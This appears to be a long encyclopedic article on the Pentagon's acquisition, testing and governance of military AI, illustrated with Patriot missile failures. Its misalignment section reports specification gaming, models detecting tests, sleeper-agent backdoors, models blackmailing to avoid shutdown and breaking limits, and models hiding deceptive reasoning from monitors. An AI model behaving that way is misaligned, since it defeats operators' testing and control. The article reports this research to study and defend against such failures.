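# The role of defence organisations in AI ethics and safety governance

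## How armed forces acquire and test AI, and what is in dispute

Defence organisations are the ministries, armed services, research agencies and test offices that develop, buy and use military technology. They set rules for their own artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and as customers they influence what AI companies build through their money and demands. The best documented is the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. Its staff use AI to draft orders, sort intelligence, guide drones and propose targets for air strikes. Much of that software comes from companies that built it for other customers.

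### Buying from companies with civilian customers

Traditionally, an armed service specifies what it needs, pays a contractor to develop it, and may wait a decade or more for an aircraft or missile that few other customers could lawfully buy. With AI, companies had developed the product before the military ordered it. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, cites Stanford University researchers who found that industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 percent the year before. Corporate investment in AI passed $250 billion in 2024, while the agreements the Pentagon signed with four leading AI companies in July 2025 were capped at $200 million each. The Pentagon office in charge called this a "commercial-first approach", according to the trade publication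 MeriTalk.

AI also differs from equipment such as a fighter aircraft, which the air force holds once it is delivered. An AI model often stays on its maker's servers or is maintained by its maker, who keeps changing it. Most of the contracts that GAO examined in depth were for services, and officials running some of the more sophisticated projects thought the quality of the supplier's service mattered more to results than the quality of the algorithm. Army officials told GAO that the old pattern of five years of development followed by years of upkeep does not suit a technology that changes this fast.

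AI companies also set usage policies that limit what customers may do with their models, whereas arms makers do not normally restrict what an air force may bomb. An AI company that earns most of its money from office workers and programmers has to protect its reputation with them, and it employs engineers who may never have expected to work on weapons. It can also afford to lose a military contract, which a missile manufacturer usually cannot.

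### The Pentagon bodies involved

The Chief Digital and AI Office leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI. A December 2021 memorandum made it the successor to a centre founded in 2018 and had its chief report directly to the deputy secretary, the Pentagon's second-in-command. In August 2025 the deputy secretary moved the office down a level, to report to the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service, in *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), called this "an effective demotion"; defenders of the move said it would bring laboratory research closer to battlefield use. The office leads policy on responsible AI, which can conflict with its orders to get AI into use quickly and to report every month on the pace.

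DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, pays for research that other parts of the Pentagon may later turn into equipment. Its best-known project is ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and its recent work includes robotic vehicles that it has tested alongside Army units. It can fund work on AI reliability years before anyone has a product to sell, so people who argue that defence money makes AI safer often cite it.

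The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, proposed the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, but it had no power to enforce them (Washington Technology, *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding*, 2026). In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth merged it into a new Science, Technology and Innovation Board, promising "speed and clarity" (Department of War, *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board*, 2026).

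The operational test office, formally the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, checks whether equipment works when used by the people who will fight with it. Its director sends identical copies of each report on a major programme to the secretary of defense and Congress. Reporting to Congress has become more important as other offices have merged. Michael (2026), in *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael*, told a House subcommittee that the Chief Digital and AI Office, DARPA and several other innovation bodies now answer to one official, the under secretary for research and engineering, a post he holds. He did not list the operational test office among them.

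### From contract to use

Anthropic's Claude, a large language model (a program that reads and writes text), reached the Pentagon's classified networks through the Maven Smart System, targeting software that Palantir supplies. The system grew out of Project Maven, a programme begun in 2017 to analyse drone video with machine learning.

A supplier has the most power before it signs. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that its recourse after that depends on the type of contract. Under an ordinary federal contract, the government can order changes or end the deal for its own convenience, and a supplier who objects must usually keep working and seek compensation afterwards. Under an "other transaction" agreement, a looser form outside the main procurement rules, the parties have only the dispute procedures they wrote into it. The July 2025 deals took this form, which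 MITRE's *Acquiring Commercial Solutions* notes has been one of the Pentagon's default ways of buying software since March 2025. According to GAO, these agreements attract companies that otherwise avoid government work, but at some risk to transparency and accountability. When the model arrives inside another company's product, as Claude did, the developer's terms may be in a private contract with that company, and the Pentagon may never have signed them.

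In the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), Hegseth left less room for bargaining by giving officials 180 days to put an any-lawful-use clause into every contract for AI services. The clause lets the government use the product for any lawful purpose, even one that the supplier's usage policy forbids. Congress can still withhold money, but it does so slowly and one programme at a time.

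Test and evaluation follow the contract. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its specification, and operational testing gives it to typical users in realistic combat conditions. Under *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, the operational test director must approve the test plan for a major programme in writing, the contractor's employees may take part only in roles they would also fill in combat, and full production cannot begin until the director has reported. However, the report need not be favourable, and the Pentagon may send a system into operation before the report is complete. A language model sold as a service is also not manufactured, so there is no production to delay.

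Thorough testing takes years and still misses problems. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, gives the example of the Fire Scout, an unmanned Navy helicopter. The Navy awarded the contract in 2012 and the aircraft flew a year later, but it was not cleared for operations until 2019. Even so, accidents grounded the fleet for months in 2020.

Nobody wrote down the rules that a trained AI model follows, so testers must infer its limits from its behaviour. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how. Developers train the model on one set of data and tune it on another. Developers and testers share a third set for measuring what the finished model can do. Testers also hold an independent set that the developers never see, which includes unfamiliar situations and faulty inputs. A model that has only learned the peculiarities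 of its training data should do badly on this set. Evaluators must also consider safety, how far people can interpret the model's decisions, and the 2020 ethical principles.

Most of this does not apply to our language model. The manual, as issued in December 2024, does not cover generative AI, which includes language models, because test procedures for it were not yet mature. General testing policy still applies, and *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) reports that Congress has since ordered the Pentagon to set up a team to write standards and testing procedures for AI models, with a deadline of June 2026. For now, though, the most detailed rules suit an image classifier better than the systems the Pentagon most wants to buy. According to Steckler, a May 2025 memorandum also cut the operational test office's staff by nearly 74 percent, leaving far fewer people to apply the rules.

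Next, before the model can run on a particular network, an official must grant an authorisation to operate, a formal decision that the software is secure enough. Courtney, a Navy engineering officer, found that this process routinely takes three to six months or longer in all three services. The Army often needs one authorisation for its office networks and another for the field. Hegseth, however, wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release.

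The Department of War strategy created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech that Air University reported in *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth listed authorisation and testing among the barriers that the Pentagon now treats as "operational risks". An official who refuses to sign off on a system may therefore have to defend the refusal to a board set up to remove such barriers. The board can probably waive much of the AI testing manual, though not the law on testing major programmes.

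Armed forces can easily field AI products that are websites. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house platform for commercial language models, drew more than 1.4 million users in its first five months, according to Michael's figures. In a combat unit, the commander has a say in fielding. A defence official told Steckler that during the fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces in 2024, a US warship's captain put off installing an AI-based software update because the captain was unsure about relying on it in battle.

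The last check is the person who approves the use of force, under the law of armed conflict and the local rules of engagement. How strict this check is depends on the war. Pilots reported waiting five minutes for clearance to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. The supplier's engineers have no formal role at this or any earlier stage. The supplier itself has little power at this point unless it runs the model, in which case its filters may block a request as it arrives. Otherwise, as Tillipman points out, it can only withdraw the technology altogether, after the use it objected to has happened.

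### Ethics, safety and governance

In a 2019 study for the US Navy, the research organisation CNA complained that safety looked like "the forgotten stepchild of ethics" in the Pentagon's AI work. Public debate often blurs the two. AI ethics concerns which uses of AI are right and who is responsible for them, while AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious unintended harm. For example, whether an army should let software recommend individual people as targets is an ethical question, while how often the software mistakes a farmer for a gunman is a safety question. CNA's examples of safety failures were civilian casualties, fire on friendly troops and accidental escalation between states.

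Governance puts ethics and safety into practice through laws, contracts, test offices, and officials with the authority to say no. An armed force can have admirable principles but poor governance if nobody who applies those principles can delay a system.

Harm from AI also has different causes, which call for different remedies. In an accident, the system fails at the task its users gave it. Steckler recounts that US Marines once evaded an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. If the camera had been guarding a real base, the failure could have killed people inside. Better data and harder tests reduce accidents.

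Misalignment is the pursuit of an objective other than the one the developers or operators intended. For example, a planning system rewarded for the number of targets it nominates might learn to describe doubtful targets with more confidence than the evidence allows, because confident descriptions get approved. The system would be competent and might score very well in tests. Hegseth touched on this kind of problem in the Department of War strategy, where he asked staff to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

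Misuse occurs when a user intends harm and the system carries it out as instructed. An officer who has a language model compile files on peaceful protesters in the officer's own country is misusing it, even if the model works perfectly.

An armed force has strong reason to prevent accidents and misalignment, since both make its weapons unreliable. Its interest in preventing misuse is less certain, because the wrong order may come from its own commander or the government it serves. An AI that always obeys would remove much of the danger of misalignment but leave the danger of misuse unchanged or make it worse. Pentagon testing does cover misuse. The Department of Defense manual describes system safety in terms of limiting accidents, mistakes and misuse that could harm "users, equipment, or other systems", a phrase that does not mention civilians.

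### What people disagree about

People disagree about whether defence organisations improve AI safety. Those who think they do argue that soldiers die when their equipment fails, so armed forces have the motive, the money and the testing tradition to demand better AI than civilian buyers do. Opponents reply that military rivalry rewards whoever fields a system first, and that secrecy hides failures others could learn from. Some critics think reliability is the wrong measure, because a dependable weapon does more harm in a wrongful war. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, is closer to the middle, arguing that armed forces should buy AI faster but modernise testing and human oversight rather than remove them, because troops will not use systems they do not trust.

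The other dispute is whether friction between the military and the technology industry makes AI safer. Thousands of Google employees protested against their company's work on Project Maven in 2018, and in 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Supporters believe such refusals expose to the public decisions that officials and contractors would otherwise make in private. Sceptics expect less scrupulous suppliers to take over the work, and many add that neither a company nor its staff should overrule an elected government on defence. Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to set the limits, because a contract binds only the parties who signed it and leaves the government to interpret what is lawful when it uses the technology.

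## The case that armed forces can make AI safer

People who expect armed forces to make AI safer usually rely on four claims. An armed force suffers when its equipment fails, so it wants equipment that works. It has tested aircraft, missiles and explosives for generations. Commanders and the law of armed conflict make particular people responsible for what a weapon does. And defence ministries can afford to reject unsafe products or fund safety research that companies neglect. If all this is true, military demand should produce more reliable AI than civilian demand alone. Civilians should benefit too, since armed forces now buy much of the same software they do.

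The Patriot, an American air defence missile, is a good test of the claims about motive and testing. Its failures in two wars led to deaths on its own side, and investigators published much of what they found. It tracked and classified targets by itself and could fire with little human involvement, though it was not AI in the modern sense because programmers wrote its rules by hand.

### A clock error at Dhahran, 1991

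On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 Americans, more than any other attack of the war, and wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The Patriot battery protecting the air base there never fired.

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time. Once the radar had detected a missile, the computer used the missile's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The radar then processed only what it found in a small region around that position, called the range gate. The clock counted in tenths of a second, and the computer lost a little precision when it converted the count into a decimal number that fitted into 24 bits. The resulting timing error was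 just under a millionth of the time since the crew had switched the system on.

After eight hours, the clock error put the range gate off by 55 metres. After 20 hours the gate was off by 137 metres, far enough for the radar to miss a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, and by then its clock was off by a third of a second and the gate by 687 metres.

The Army had designed the Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft in Europe flying at up to twice the speed of sound, and crews were supposed to move it after a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia it ran in one place for days and faced missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound.

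On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army's Patriot office received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. The office knew that the system would lose a Scud at 50 percent. Because the shift grows in proportion to time, officials could have calculated that the system would fail after about 20 hours, but they didn't because they assumed that no American crew ran its system for that long. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack. In the meantime, the crew could have cleared the error by restarting the system, which took about a minute.

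This is fairly good evidence that an armed force wants to fix faults that kill its soldiers. Engineers corrected this one five days after hearing of it, in the middle of a war, and the Army later ran an endurance test to look for other problems that appear only after long use. But the warning had come from an ally. American commanders had chosen not to attach data recorders to their own Patriots because they feared that the recorders might shut down their only missile defence. They had good reason to keep it running, but their decision left them without the data that would have shown it was failing.

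### Two friendly aircraft, 2003

Patriots did much better against missiles in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, found that Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight of those engagements clearly succeeded, the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage.

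However, Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, according to FlightGlobal. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names the dead as Kevin Main and David Williams, who were flying the Tornado, and Nathan White, the Navy pilot. The Patriot had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. In a third incident, an American fighter pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

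The board blamed several things. Mode IV, the electronic system by which aircraft identify themselves as friendly, performed very poorly. It had already done so in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled as to why this deficiency never garners enough resolve" to get a lasting repair. Batteries also had weak links to the other radars and aircraft that might have corrected a mistake, so a crew could be working almost alone. Finally, the Army had set up the Patriot for heavy missile attacks, making its operation largely automatic and training operators to trust the software. But in Iraq, the batteries encountered nine missiles and about 41,000 friendly flights.

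The 1991 Gulf War may have contributed to this. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing in which the Army conceded that operators had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for the past 12 years and had become worse at tracking everything else in the air. After the war, the Army seems to have focused so heavily on not missing missiles that it neglected the opposite mistake, firing at something that isn't a missile.

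Exercises had repeatedly shown that the identification system was bad, although no test programme is large enough to be likely to produce a shootdown. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. If every flight carried the same risk, testers would have needed some 60,000 flights for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one shootdown, which is more than the coalition flew in the war. The testing tradition had exposed the problem, but the motive to act on the results was too weak, even though the force's own pilots were at risk.

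The board told the Army to repair Mode IV, set up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and give operators more control over the Patriot's main actions, which would require new software, displays and training. The Army was reportedly already speeding up work on Blue Force Tracking, a system for identifying friendly forces. It is hard to establish how much of the rest the Army carried out, because the board's full report is classified and the public summary came out while most of the changes were still plans.

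### When other people bear the cost

Even a force that learned from every accident might test too little, because some of the harm from an accident falls on other people. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a test would cut the risk of a serious accident by 5 percentage points. An accident would do 100 units of harm to the force, in dead soldiers, lost equipment and failed missions, and 300 to other people, including civilians near the target. Running the test would delay the system, and the delay would do 10 units of harm.

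| Illustration (invented units) | Armed force alone | Society, including the force |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an accident | 100 | 400 |
| Expected saving from the test (5 percent of that cost) | 5 | 20 |
| Cost of the delay | 10 | 10 |
| Net gain from testing | −5 | +10 |

The test costs the force 10 and gains it only 5, so the force skips it. Society would gain 20, which makes the test worth running. The force skips it even though it values its own soldiers fully and is neither careless nor malicious.

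The force would choose to test if it had to bear more than a third of the harm to others, for example through compensation or punishment by voters, because its loss from an accident would then exceed 200. Faster testing would also work, because even a force that ignored outsiders entirely would accept a delay if the resulting loss were below 5. This is a good argument for spending money on test ranges and staff. But if the loss from the delay were above 20, society would also want to skip the test. That can happen in a war, when troops have no other protection.

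The example also assumes that the force knows how likely a failure is. In February 1991, Army officials believed that hardly anyone ran a Patriot for eight hours at a stretch. They therefore considered the danger negligible and gave crews no time limit, even though the potential victims in the barracks were all on their own side.

### Finding out who was responsible

An armed force can usually say who ordered the use of a weapon and who approved it for service. In its 2019 study for the Navy, CNA listed rigorous requirements, formal testing and legal reviews of weapons as evidence that the Pentagon takes safety seriously. Military failures are also investigated. After Dhahran, the chairman of a House subcommittee asked GAO to examine the Army's software, and the auditors read the relevant parts of the program. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army's inspector general and the Air Force investigated,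 and the Defense Science Board heard from both and from the manufacturer, Raytheon.

But nobody can assign responsibility properly without knowing what happened, and the board found that investigators often had too little data to establish the exact causes of the 2003 incidents. It is also unclear who deserves most of the blame when operators trust a system as the Army trained them to. The officials who left a known identification fault in place for years seem at least as responsible as the crews, but they were much further removed from the decision to fire.

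The cause of a failure can be even harder to find when AI is involved. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a research agenda published in June, treats accountability as an unsolved technical problem. Some of the worst failures develop over a long series of interactions, and the original mistake may be a small one near the beginning. DARPA wants methods that can identify that mistake without access to the inside of the model. Military customers will often need such methods because many of them use models that stay on the supplier's servers. Until someone develops them, a commander can be legally responsible for an AI system's action that nobody can explain.

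### Why misalignment escapes ordinary testing

CNA's study separated the risks of AI technology in general, such as bias, from the risks of using it in a particular mission. CNA thought the Navy could manage mission risks through its own experiments and new ways of operating, but would need help from industry and universities with the technical risks. That still seems right. Misalignment is a technical risk, and an armed force's experience with missiles is of limited help in managing it.

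*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains that military testing has worked reasonably well for conventional software because engineers can follow its rules step by step. GAO's auditors did this with the Patriot's clock. A neural network has no such written rules. Its behaviour comes from as many as trillions of numbers acquired in training, and engineers cannot predict what the system will do in a new situation by reading them.

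Training can go wrong through specification gaming, where the system earns its reward without doing the task. In one experiment, people watched a robotic arm through a camera and rewarded it for grasping an object. The arm learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. In another failure, goal misgeneralisation, the reward is correct but the system learns the wrong goal. Researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right.

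Both systems would pass any test that resembled their training. The unfamiliar situations in the Pentagon's independent test data might reveal the agent's flaw, but only if a tester thinks to move the coin. Improving the system does not help either because, as CNAS points out, a targeting system that has learned to look for the wrong things will find more of them as it gets better.

A language model may also detect that it is being tested. In some of Anthropic's tests for misalignment, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the network linked to this suspicion, the model misbehaved more. Anthropic researchers have also trained "sleeper agents", models that behave well until they meet a trigger. These models passed standard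 safety evaluations, and further safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. A model that can distinguish an exercise from a war may behave differently in each, so even realistic operational testing could miss misbehaviour.

Some of the evidence is weaker than it sounds. In the best-known experiment, from June 2025, leading models with access to a fictional company's email often blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down. Critics called the scenario contrived, and CNAS accepted in March 2026 that models had so far misbehaved worse in experiments than in real use. That became less reassuring over the summer. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, describe several incidents from July and August in which frontier models broke through the limits set for them and acted against real computer systems. Some of these incidents began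 as tests of hacking ability, so they don't show how often a model would do this in ordinary work.

CNAS suspects that misalignment is more likely in military settings. War is full of situations that training did not cover, and an enemy will try to create more of them. Training data also contains many stories about military AI turning on its operators, and there is some evidence that such stories affect how models behave. Developers also train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, whereas soldiers and spies must keep secrets, deceive opponents and sometimes kill. A military model would have to do these things when authorised and at no other time.

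The last of these arguments is probably the strongest, since it follows from the job itself. The others are plausible guesses, and CNAS acknowledges that researchers have hardly studied whether a military setting changes a model's behaviour. If it does, an armed force cannot simply adopt a civilian supplier's safety results, because they come from a model trained and tested for different work.

### Trust as a limit on adoption

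CNAS's most interesting argument for optimism is that armed forces will want AI they can trust. Until recently, AI was not good enough for the hardest military tasks, so organisations lost little by restricting it. An intelligence model had access to only some of the data, a planning model could not issue orders, and a hacking model worked in an isolated environment under human supervision. As models improve, these restrictions hold back more of what they could do. A planning system is far more useful when connected to the command network, and a hacking system when it can reach the open internet. CNAS expects that the main limit on adoption will then be whether anyone trusts the model enough to grant it that access.

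If so, armed forces have a reason to pay for safety, and the country with the most trustworthy models gains a military advantage. Developers have a similar commercial interest, but CNAS thinks that competition for market share makes it hard for them to move scarce researchers and computing power away from the next release. A large customer that insisted on evidence of alignment could make them more willing to do so.

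The argument depends on commanders withholding access until they have such evidence. They may take the risk instead, as the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy encourages them to, particularly if they think a rival is about to do so. CNAS describes the strategy's urgency as appropriate, but still thinks buyers should test for misalignment separately from general reliability.

An ill-informed buyer can make matters worse. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes this reasoning describes a plan to deceive the user. If the Pentagon refused to buy any model that did this, a supplier could comply by training the model not to write such plans down. The model might then go on deceiving people with no sign of it in its reasoning. CNAS wants national security agencies to have staff who understand alignment research, since alignment failures can differ from ordinary unreliability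 in counterintuitive ways.

It also recommends test environments that closely imitate real military networks, so that it is harder for models to recognise a test. Before an agency uses a model for sensitive work, a team should play the part of a misaligned model, with the same access to email and code, and try to get past the safeguards and do harm. This exercise suits armed forces well because they already test their defences against human intruders in a similar way. It also tests what would happen if the model were misaligned, which avoids the hardest question, whether the model is aligned.

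CNAS also suggests that agencies with sensitive uses buy from at least two independent developers, so that a hidden fault in one model does not affect all their systems and a second model can check the first. It recommends that agencies pay outside evaluators instead of relying on developers' claims, and that they support cryptographic methods that would let a developer prove how it trained a model without revealing trade secrets, although these methods need more work. It also recommends that the government give outside experts security clearances before an emergency occurs.

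A defence ministry has the power to do most of this. But demanding evidence from suppliers is of little use without skilled staff to judge it, and the Pentagon has cut the office that oversees operational testing.

### DARPA's research on control and alignment

CNAS also wants federal agencies, including DARPA, to pay for alignment research that companies neglect. AI Forge does some of this. DARPA runs it with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that evaluates AI models. They set its agenda after a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies.

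The June agenda set out 15 research challenges in interpretability (understanding why a model does what it does), control (keeping its behaviour in line with its operators' intentions) and robustness against deliberate attack. DARPA argues that companies underfund such work when it has no immediate commercial payoff. Civilian customers can often tolerate an occasional wrong answer, and few of them need software that works across several levels of secrecy or meets military certification standards.

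Several challenges address the weaknesses that CNAS described. DARPA writes that fixed benchmarks do not reliably predict how AI agents perform in real use, and that capable agents can game them once they recognise a test. It wants evaluators to disrupt the environment during a test, probe for deception, and estimate the risk of rare disasters as well as average performance. It also wants models that recognise when a task is beyond their abilities and ask a human for help. In the Patriot's case, a system that could report its uncertainty about a radar track might have been more useful than a faster one.

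However, speed is still part of the programme's purpose. One challenge concerns systems that keep learning from new data during operations, which an enemy could corrupt by feeding them false information. The agenda states that the operational benefits outweigh the risks and asks researchers to make the technique secure. An agency concerned only with safety might first have asked whether anyone should field such systems.

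The funding is modest. In *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, Marge (2026), who manages the programme at DARPA, offered universities projects of up to a year, worth from $750,000 to $3 million or more. A $3 million project would cost 1.5 percent of the ceiling on one of the agreements that the Pentagon signed with AI companies in July 2025. But universities would also get access to models and computing power that they could not normally afford.

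DARPA intends to update the agenda every six months. The second version, which GovSignals hosts on the programme's online forum, cuts the list to nine challenges and adds assurance as a fourth research area. Assurance here means having good grounds to trust a system in a particular mission, and still having them as the mission and conditions change. Winning teams must demonstrate their results to the programme's governing council after 12 months, so there will probably be few results to judge before 2027.

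AE Studio, a company that does alignment research for government customers, runs a much smaller DARPA project called AICRAFT. It invited researchers to apply by 27 March 2026 with ideas that they could test in two weeks. It planned to choose six and give each a team of engineers, who would do at least 60 hours of work. Each researcher would contribute about four hours and receive a $1,000 stipend. The most promising pilot might get three more months. AE Studio believes that alignment researchers have more ideas than time to test them, and that general machine learning engineers, who are much easier to find, could do most of the work. The Pentagon funds AICRAFT as basic research, without a particular weapon in mind. No results appear to be public yet.

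AICRAFT's supporters say the Pentagon will build AI whether or not alignment researchers help, so a boycott would only leave it with less reliable systems. Opponents object to helping an armed force build AI that carries out its orders more faithfully, whatever the orders are. The supporters' argument also conflicts somewhat with the idea that a lack of trust will limit adoption. If commanders are holding AI back because they don't trust it, successful alignment research will lead them to use more of it, in more dangerous roles. Each system would be less likely to go wrong, but there would be more of them, so the total number of accidents could rise or fall, and each accident could do more damage.

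### What practitioners think

People who work in national security seem to want more caution than the Pentagon's strategy allows. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 of them between 30 April and 15 July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the project. The researchers sent 350 invitations through their professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. All the respondents were based in the United States, and 87 percent had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. This method tends to attract people who already think AI risk matters, so the results do not represent the profession as a whole.

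In the survey, 38 percent of respondents wanted a balance between speed and safety in AI development, 32 percent leaned towards safety and 29 percent towards speed. Only 10 percent would prioritise developing AI that is both highly autonomous and general in purpose. Of the measures for reducing catastrophic risk that the survey asked about, respondents rated test and evaluation highest and international coordination lowest. Either 74 or 79 percent considered test and evaluation effective (the report gives both figures).

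They were much less confident that humans would stay in control of AI. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will be operating outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, but they disagreed widely, with the middle half of the answers running from 15 to 75 percent. The report also highlights that 61 percent put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. That figure comes from the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, and it includes 16 percent whose estimate fell in the same range as their limit. The other 45 percent clearly thought the risk was too high.

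An optional part of the survey asked whether operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. Of the 42 respondents who completed it, mostly cybersecurity experts, none was highly confident, 28 percent were somewhat confident, and 48 percent said it depended entirely on how the system was built.

In their written answers, many respondents worried that the government cannot check AI systems for itself. They said it has too few technical staff, invests too little in testing, and must rely on suppliers' claims about what a model can do. Others complained of a procurement culture in which fear of failure prevents experimentation and learning. Both complaints fit the Patriot's history, in which the Army declined to record the system's performance in one war and entered the next with an identification fault it had known about for years.

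## The case that military demand makes AI less safe

People who think military demand makes AI less safe usually accept that soldiers want equipment that works, but they think other pressures, such as fear of a rival or a supplier's wish to sell, tend to outweigh this. Some of their objections would apply to even the most careful armed force. Others concern how the Pentagon buys and tests AI now, and it could address those without giving up the technology.

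### Racing

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, considers the AI competition between the United States and China dangerous but rejects the term "arms race", which officials and headline writers often use for it. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires abnormally fast growth in military spending by two or more comparable rivals, each reacting to the other. Ordinary growth is 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 percent and can reach 25. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget, which is far too little to qualify.

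The spending argument is weaker than it was in 2021. *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice at New York University (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), puts the Pentagon's 2026 budget at $1 trillion, over 13 percent more than the year before. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion of it for autonomous systems, though that sum also covers remotely piloted drones. Still, one year's growth in one country does not meet Wallace's definition, and AI remains a small part of the budget.

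Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", meaning that one state's efforts to protect itself leave others less secure. This can happen even if neither side wants a war. If one army automates its decisions to react faster, its rival may feel forced to do the same, and both end up with less control and no advantage. Automated trading has already produced "flash crashes", in which prices collapse within moments. Financial regulators responded with circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast, but there is no equivalent regulator that can halt a war.

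Fear of falling behind can also shorten testing, because every month of delay seems to give the rival an opening. Armed forces are used to accidents, which caused nearly 32 percent of deaths among US service members between 2006 and 2020, so a somewhat unreliable system may not worry them much. Scharre's main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Four crashes during its development killed 30 people. Engineers ran 33 of the 103 tests they had planned of vortex ring state, in which a rotor loses lift by sinking into its own downwash. In April 2000 the same effect caused a crash that killed 19 people.

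The Osprey's programme manager blamed the cuts to testing on a funding deadline, which came from the budget process rather than a foreign rival. The case therefore shows that schedule pressure reduces testing, but not that racing a rival does. A slow bureaucracy does not ensure that testing comes first, either. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from first concept to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

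There is little direct evidence about racing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a game in pairs. Each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round.

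Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, contrary to what the researchers expected, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that an opponent's unsafe choice raised a player's odds of choosing unsafe next by a factor of about 1.8. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, but that result was borderline and lost statistical significance in one version of the analysis.

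This is suggestive at best, since the players were not running defence ministries and the researchers had not predicted these effects. Still, it casts some doubt on the hope that an armed force will test properly once it bears the full consequences of its accidents, because many players took risks in the game even though those risks fell entirely on themselves.

Scharre himself gives the best reply to the racing argument. Armed forces want weapons they can trust and control, so competition also gives them some reason for caution, which governments can strengthen. He recommends that governments invest in testing, tell other states how they test, stop talking about an arms race and look for codes of conduct that rivals might accept. Spending on test ranges should convince a rival more than a statement of principles, because a state that meant to neglect safety would have little reason to pay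 for test ranges.

Scharre thinks the United States should still pursue military AI, just as it can recognise the dangers of nuclear weapons without disarming alone. He sees the danger of a race as a reason to compete carefully. It would be a reason to reject all military AI only if no government could keep testing its systems while rivals rushed. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy gives some support to that pessimistic view, because it treats moving too slowly as the greater risk.

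### Lowered thresholds

Racing may explain why an armed force skips a test. Researchers at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and is critical of the industry, think AI companies are also changing what counts as passing one. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) call this "safety revisionism", meaning that developers have borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering but replaced its methods with looser ones. Khlaaf was a systems safety engineer at OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, according to the AI Now Institute's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*.

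Safety engineers start with a particular system in a particular setting. They list its hazards, the things about it that could cause harm, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. Then somebody must decide how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later pioneered risk analysis, thought that in a democracy engineers should calculate the risks and leave that decision to others. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the risks of everyday life.

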